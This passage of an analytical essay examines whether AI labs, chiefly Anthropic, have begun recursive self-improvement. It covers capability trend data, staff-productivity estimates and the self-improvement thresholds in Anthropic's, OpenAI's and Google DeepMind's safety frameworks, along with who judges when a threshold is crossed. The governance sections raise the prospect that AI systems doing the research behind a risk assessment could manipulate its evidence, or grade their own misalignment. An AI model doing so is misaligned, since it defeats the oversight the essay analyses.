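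Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend, putting it about five months ahead of schedule. If scores had the 3-point scatter used in the example, it would have just missed the bar. The score itself was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the score.

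To measure the change of pace, Anthropic fitted two straight lines and tried joining them at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one. The highest figure came from joining them at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, so little more than two models determined the new slope.

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about 1 point above the old trend. Mythos Preview could have contributed only so much to a model released that soon, though staff had probably been using it for some time. The small gain therefore doesn't quite show that Mythos Preview hadn't sped up Anthropic's research, as some readers concluded. It is better evidence that the jump was specific to Mythos Preview, perhaps because of that model's size. Todd pointed out that Mythos Preview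 cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Anthropic's own calculation counted only models that beat every earlier one, so Opus 4.7's return to the old trend could not lower the estimate.

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward, but it gave four reasons for not crediting AI with a twofold acceleration:

- Interviews with the staff involved traced the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details secret.
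- Any help in building Mythos Preview must have come from older, weaker models.
- Staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much.
- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself shrank when Anthropic followed them up. In some cases it had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

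Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, disputed two of these. (Redwood is a nonprofit that works on AI safety.) If weak models had caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause a larger one, so the second reason was hardly reassuring. As for the third, Greenblatt used the same equation that Tadepalli later borrowed. With labor four times as fast and no extra chips, software progress goes about 2.15 times as fast. If software supplies two-thirds of all progress and training compute the rest, the overall speedup is

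2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

On these assumptions, a doubling would take a labor speedup of about 5.3 times, far less than 40. But Greenblatt didn't believe the fourfold figure. He guessed that researchers were working about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula would make overall progress less than 20% faster. Redwood Research also complained that the survey was "approximately the only direct public evidence" of the acceleration, although Anthropic had published almost nothing about how the survey was done.

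Todd compared five explanations for why Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals. Anthropic might also have increased training compute by an amount it couldn't repeat. Models might be learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or AI might have made the researchers fast enough to triple their progress. Todd thought AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, far too little to triple it, and found a fluke or a large training run most plausible.

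Outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's public index, but one of Todd's readers pointed out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores. They were therefore not the independent evidence against an acceleration that they had seemed to be. The two charts used different methods to convert the same measurements.

Todd decided it was too early to tell and listed what to watch over the next three months, mainly whether the next one or two big releases also landed above the trend and how Mythos Preview did on METR's long tasks. He also listed the price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but had just risen by 30% in four months. That could mean AI was making each chip more valuable, or just that a few coding products had become very popular.

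Later models were the most informative of these. The unreleased models in METR's November assessment were evidence against a one-time jump, but settling even that took seven months and access to private data. Todd's verdict was right for the spring, but readers would have been wrong to take it as reassurance.

### What nobody can measure yet

The pace had roughly doubled, but that didn't settle whether the loop sustains itself, because a loop with k at 0.5 can also double progress without running away. The two cases differ in what happens over later rounds. Anthropic had faced the same problem in April, when it noted that a rise in the trend reflects help from earlier models, and that nobody had yet observed what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

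Forecasts that differ greatly about the long term can agree about the next year. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is transforming research and expects a year or more of rapid progress. But Lambert thinks friction will cancel a growing share of the gains, because agents are good at raising a single score while the best researchers make many ideas work together, and because adding more agents brings more repetition. Lambert therefore expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would also predict a year of rapid progress, so seeing one wouldn't show which forecast is right.

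Fitting curves to past data doesn't clearly separate takeoff from steady progress either. Epoch AI tried eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested how well each predicted results for models not used in the fit. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Three of the four measures had sped up, but these were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

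### Is a blurred line good enough?

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the start of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is "not technically one singular moment," but he finds it very useful to think of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest. By then, people are increasingly out of the loop, progress is speeding up in a way that leads to further speedup, and we can expect this to continue through what would previously have been many years of progress.

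A good answer to the paradox of the heap is that a word can have clear cases on both sides of a blurred middle, and nobody needs to find the exact grain that turns a pile into a heap. Likewise, an AI lab in 2019 was clearly not in a takeoff, but a lab would clearly be in one if its models designed their own successors, each better than the last and developed in less time.

The line is hard to draw partly because the evidence is uncertain. At Anthropic in late 2026, people were increasingly out of the loop, and the pace of progress had probably risen, if METR is right. But the claim that acceleration will continue is a forecast, and informed people disagree about it. Davidson thinks acceleration might or might not continue on a fixed amount of compute, and Lambert expects friction to prevent it. Mowshowitz calls our observations of the past noisy and tells readers to prepare both for recursive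 self-improvement (RSI) arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving. By his own standard, RSI doesn't seem to have clearly begun.

The headlights comparison also makes the problem look easier than it is. Dusk is short, everyone can see it, and a driver who switches on the lights twenty minutes early loses nothing. The ambiguous stage of AI self-improvement has lasted since at least 2023, most of the evidence is private, and a company that slows down too early may fall behind its rivals. A gradual takeoff would give analysts plenty of data, but the ambiguous stage would be very long. In a fast takeoff, that stage would be short and might end before enough models had been released for analysts to detect it.

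The committee that dates American recessions has a similar problem, and usually announces the start of one months after the fact. That delay is fine for historians, but a company deciding whether to train its next model can't wait that long. It needs a line it can check in advance, even if the line's exact position is somewhat arbitrary.

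## Where have companies and policy groups drawn the line?

Whatever "takeoff" means, an AI company has to decide whether to train a model, let its staff use it or sell it. Better defenses against theft can take years to build, so someone has to state in advance what would make them necessary. Otherwise people will argue about the definition when a rival is about to release a model and delay would hurt the company most. A written threshold also lets outsiders check on the company. Anthropic had to publish a threshold before METR could write, in November 2026, that the company might have crossed it.

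The company frameworks that set these lines have also influenced the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic sets its threshold for AI self-improvement in its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8. The threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI R&D, because it considers this field easier to assess and thinks faster AI progress could bring on the other dangers very quickly.

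A model can meet the threshold in two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration," which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
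- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to hiring or extra compute, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, or 9 times the effective compute. At double the rate, a year brings 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling staff productivity would therefore fall well short of doubling the rate of progress.

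Anthropic reached this wording after several revisions. It added a threshold for AI R&D in October 2024, then split it in March 2025 into a lower level for automating entry-level research and a higher level for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. That month, Anthropic also rewrote the threshold as whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

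The July revision also covers a case in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that progress would fall to half its old pace, but AI brings it back up to that pace. Half of all progress would then depend on AI, but Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the steady trend might continue. It wants the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement," and admits that this has been hard to turn into a practical test. The threshold is probably the closest thing any company has to an official test for takeoff, although the word "dramatic" excludes most of what the plain onset definition includes.

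### From "not yet" to "imminently"

Anthropic's first evidence about where it stood relative to the line was poor. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a "no".

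In the same May review, METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI R&D before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic therefore reached a sound conclusion, but if the answer had been different, its method might not have revealed this in time.

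The next report came in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it, but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic said it saw signs that AI was accelerating its R&D. It had not yet seen the pace double, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

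Anthropic's public report said the company had "not yet" reached a factor of two, while the private version's central estimate was just below two. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which is a fair reason for saying "not yet." But readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the company was at 1.2 or 1.9. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

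On November 5, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated R&D. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published 113 days after July 15. A company moving at twice its earlier pace would make progress in that time that would previously have taken more than seven months.

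Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model.

In early November, Anthropic also addressed the question in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors can sue a company for omitting serious risks from an S-1, so the statement may be more cautious than a forecast. Still, within three months Anthropic had gone from saying publicly that it had not yet met the threshold to saying that it might do so imminently.

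Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line, based on METR's acceleration assessment. METR estimated that the pace had about doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI. This reading fits the rule well, because the rule requires only that AI's role be plausible, and a doubling that Anthropic expects counts as much as one it has observed. The strongest argument against it is that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times. The rule also requires that further acceleration seem likely, and forecasters disagree about whether it is.

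### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind look for

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in 2026 sounds close to this level, though an intern's work differs from a mid-career engineer's.

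OpenAI defines the "Critical" level as full automation of AI R&D and gives two indicators of it. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One is acceleration, where AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other is automation, where AI can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. An earlier version gave "2x" the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. The September version gives no number, so it is more flexible, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that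 Google DeepMind has crossed the line.

| Threshold | What it measures | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, acceleration | Speed: twice the old pace, plausibly because of AI | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger security and monitoring; outside review if the public report is heavily redacted |
| Anthropic, substitution | Ability: replacing all its researchers at up to five times the cost | The same two people | The same measures |
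| OpenAI, High | Ability: help equal to a good research engineer for everyone | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Autonomy, or five times the 2024 speed | The same leaders | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed: substantially above historical rates | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security and a safety review |
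| Google DeepMind, automation | Autonomy: doing all the work of any AI research team | The same bodies | Still tighter security and a safety review |

OpenAI's Critical level has the strictest consequence and is one of the highest thresholds. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is lower and more precise, but crossing it does not by itself require the company to stop.

### Who decides that the line is crossed

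All three companies judge for themselves whether their models have crossed the line. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Both are co-founders. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. A risk report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

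Anthropic has promised a full external review if its models cross the automated R&D threshold and the public risk report is significantly redacted. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed, so if it wrongly decides that one has not, it also avoids the compulsory review that might correct the mistake. The trust can ask for a review at any time. In August, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so and urged it to ask next time.

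METR reviewed the August report anyway, under terms that varied by section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the section on automated R&D, METR saw far more data but could publish much less of it.

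AI itself may soon affect these judgments. Anthropic's policy warns that, at the threshold, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence, so it calls for very high standards of proof. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. This review isn't a problem while people do the main analysis, but it would be if they came to depend on the model's assessment of itself.

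### What happens after a crossing

Anthropic's original policy went much further by committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead."

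The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI checks for threats, and regular tests of Claude's behavior. The industry recommendations are far more demanding. They call for developers to be able to protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers, including those backed by major states, and against their own employees, including the chief executive. They also call for developers to make a strong argument that their models have not picked up dangerous goals.

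Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard alone. It promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. If several companies are close together and some are careless, neither promise applies, though Anthropic remains free to pause. A threshold would be most useful for slowing development in that case, but there it mostly determines what Anthropic has to prepare and disclose.

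The argument for this arrangement, which may be right, is that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. But it also means that Anthropic crossing its line doesn't necessarily mean anything has stopped.

### Two warnings without a number

In September 2026 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and an Anthropic co-founder published a white paper on the danger of an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group expects such an explosion once AI can automate its own improvement. They estimate that when models reach expert-level ability in R&D, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks.

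Parts of this could be tested. A year of progress in six weeks would be nearly nine times the old pace, which would be obvious on any capabilities index that still worked. But by then the explosion would be well under way, and the signatories warn that once it begins, "the window for action may close." Expert-level ability would give an earlier signal if researchers could agree on which tasks an expert must be able to do. The signatories also say an explosion is far from certain, because limited compute, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. Olson reports that they want governments to have more insight into the automation of AI R&D and ways to slow it down, along with independent evaluators and mandatory incident reporting. Those requests make sense even without an exact threshold, because governments would need this information to set one.

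In a November 30 speech published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK prime minister Andy Burnham drew the line at a different point, where AI improves itself without human direction. This is close to the strict criterion for recursive self-improvement. He warned that this tipping point could be near and called on nations to agree that humans must always stay in control.

Burnham's tipping point can't be tested until someone defines "direction." If a person chooses the goal and AI agents do everything else for three months, some people would say that a human directed the work. Anthropic's figure of 26% counts work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, so it includes cases much like this. Anyone checking for the tipping point would have to know which decisions people must still make, and whether approving an AI's proposal counts as making one. The Institute for Security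 and Technology similarly doesn't specify how much improvement would make a system "meaningfully more capable."

Politicians may not need that precision to begin negotiations. They would need it to write an agreement that anyone could enforce.

### Where the lines would fall in one lab

The hypothetical lab makes these thresholds easier to compare. It at first produced a new model every 23 months, with 20 months of research and three months of training, and AI took over a growing share of its research tasks.

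| Line | AI's share of research tasks | Months per new model |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the old pace | 57.5% | 11.5 |
| Five times the old pace | 92% | 4.6 |
| AI does all the research | 100% | 3 |

The lab crosses a line set at a twofold speedup while people still do more than two-fifths of the research tasks. It reaches full autonomy last, when new models are already arriving nearly eight times as fast as they used to. The order could be different in a real lab, where some tasks matter much more than others and new models don't all improve by the same amount. But a company that waited for full autonomy would probably go through a very large acceleration first.

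A factor of two is still an arbitrary choice. Nothing special happens to the lab at 57.5%, and 1.8 or 2.5 would have been just as defensible. But people can measure, at least roughly, whether a lab has reached it, and they can argue about the measurement.

Much of that argument will be about the baseline. Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. In April the company put the earlier rate at 13.6 points a year, which makes the recent rate 2.1 times the earlier one. METR's comparison implies an earlier rate of about 15, which makes the ratio 1.9. The two baselines may not be strictly comparable, because the index may have changed somewhat between April and November. But a difference of less than two points a year in the baseline is enough to move Anthropic from one side of its line to the other.

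The requirement to use the *fastest* earlier rate could matter even more. If the baseline is the faster trend that Epoch AI found for reasoning models from 2024, Anthropic's present pace might be little faster than the baseline, and it would have to double again to reach the threshold. The rule doesn't specify whether progress at other companies counts.

A test of speed could give a false alarm about a loop that fades, since such a loop can also double the pace. Anthropic's second condition is meant to exclude this case by requiring that further acceleration be likely, but nobody can yet measure k well enough to apply it with confidence. A test of speed could also miss the start of a slow but self-sustaining loop. In the standard growth equation, with r at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, such a loop needs about 55 months to reach twice its initial pace. The wait would be shorter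 under Anthropic's rule, whose baseline dates from before AI contributed much.

Tests of ability and autonomy are closer than measures of pace to what people mean by AI improving itself. A developer could, in principle, run these tests on a new model before its staff start using it, whereas a change of pace shows up only after several models. But nobody has a convincing test for whether a model could replace a whole research staff. In February, Anthropic tried to test this by surveying its employees, and METR's criticism of the survey shows how little such answers can establish.

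It would probably be best to have several of these thresholds, with modest consequences for the early ones. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. The share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision would be a natural measure. A company could commit to an outside review when that share reached 25%, whether or not its executives thought anything dramatic had begun. Anthropic would have reached that threshold in August, by its own figures.
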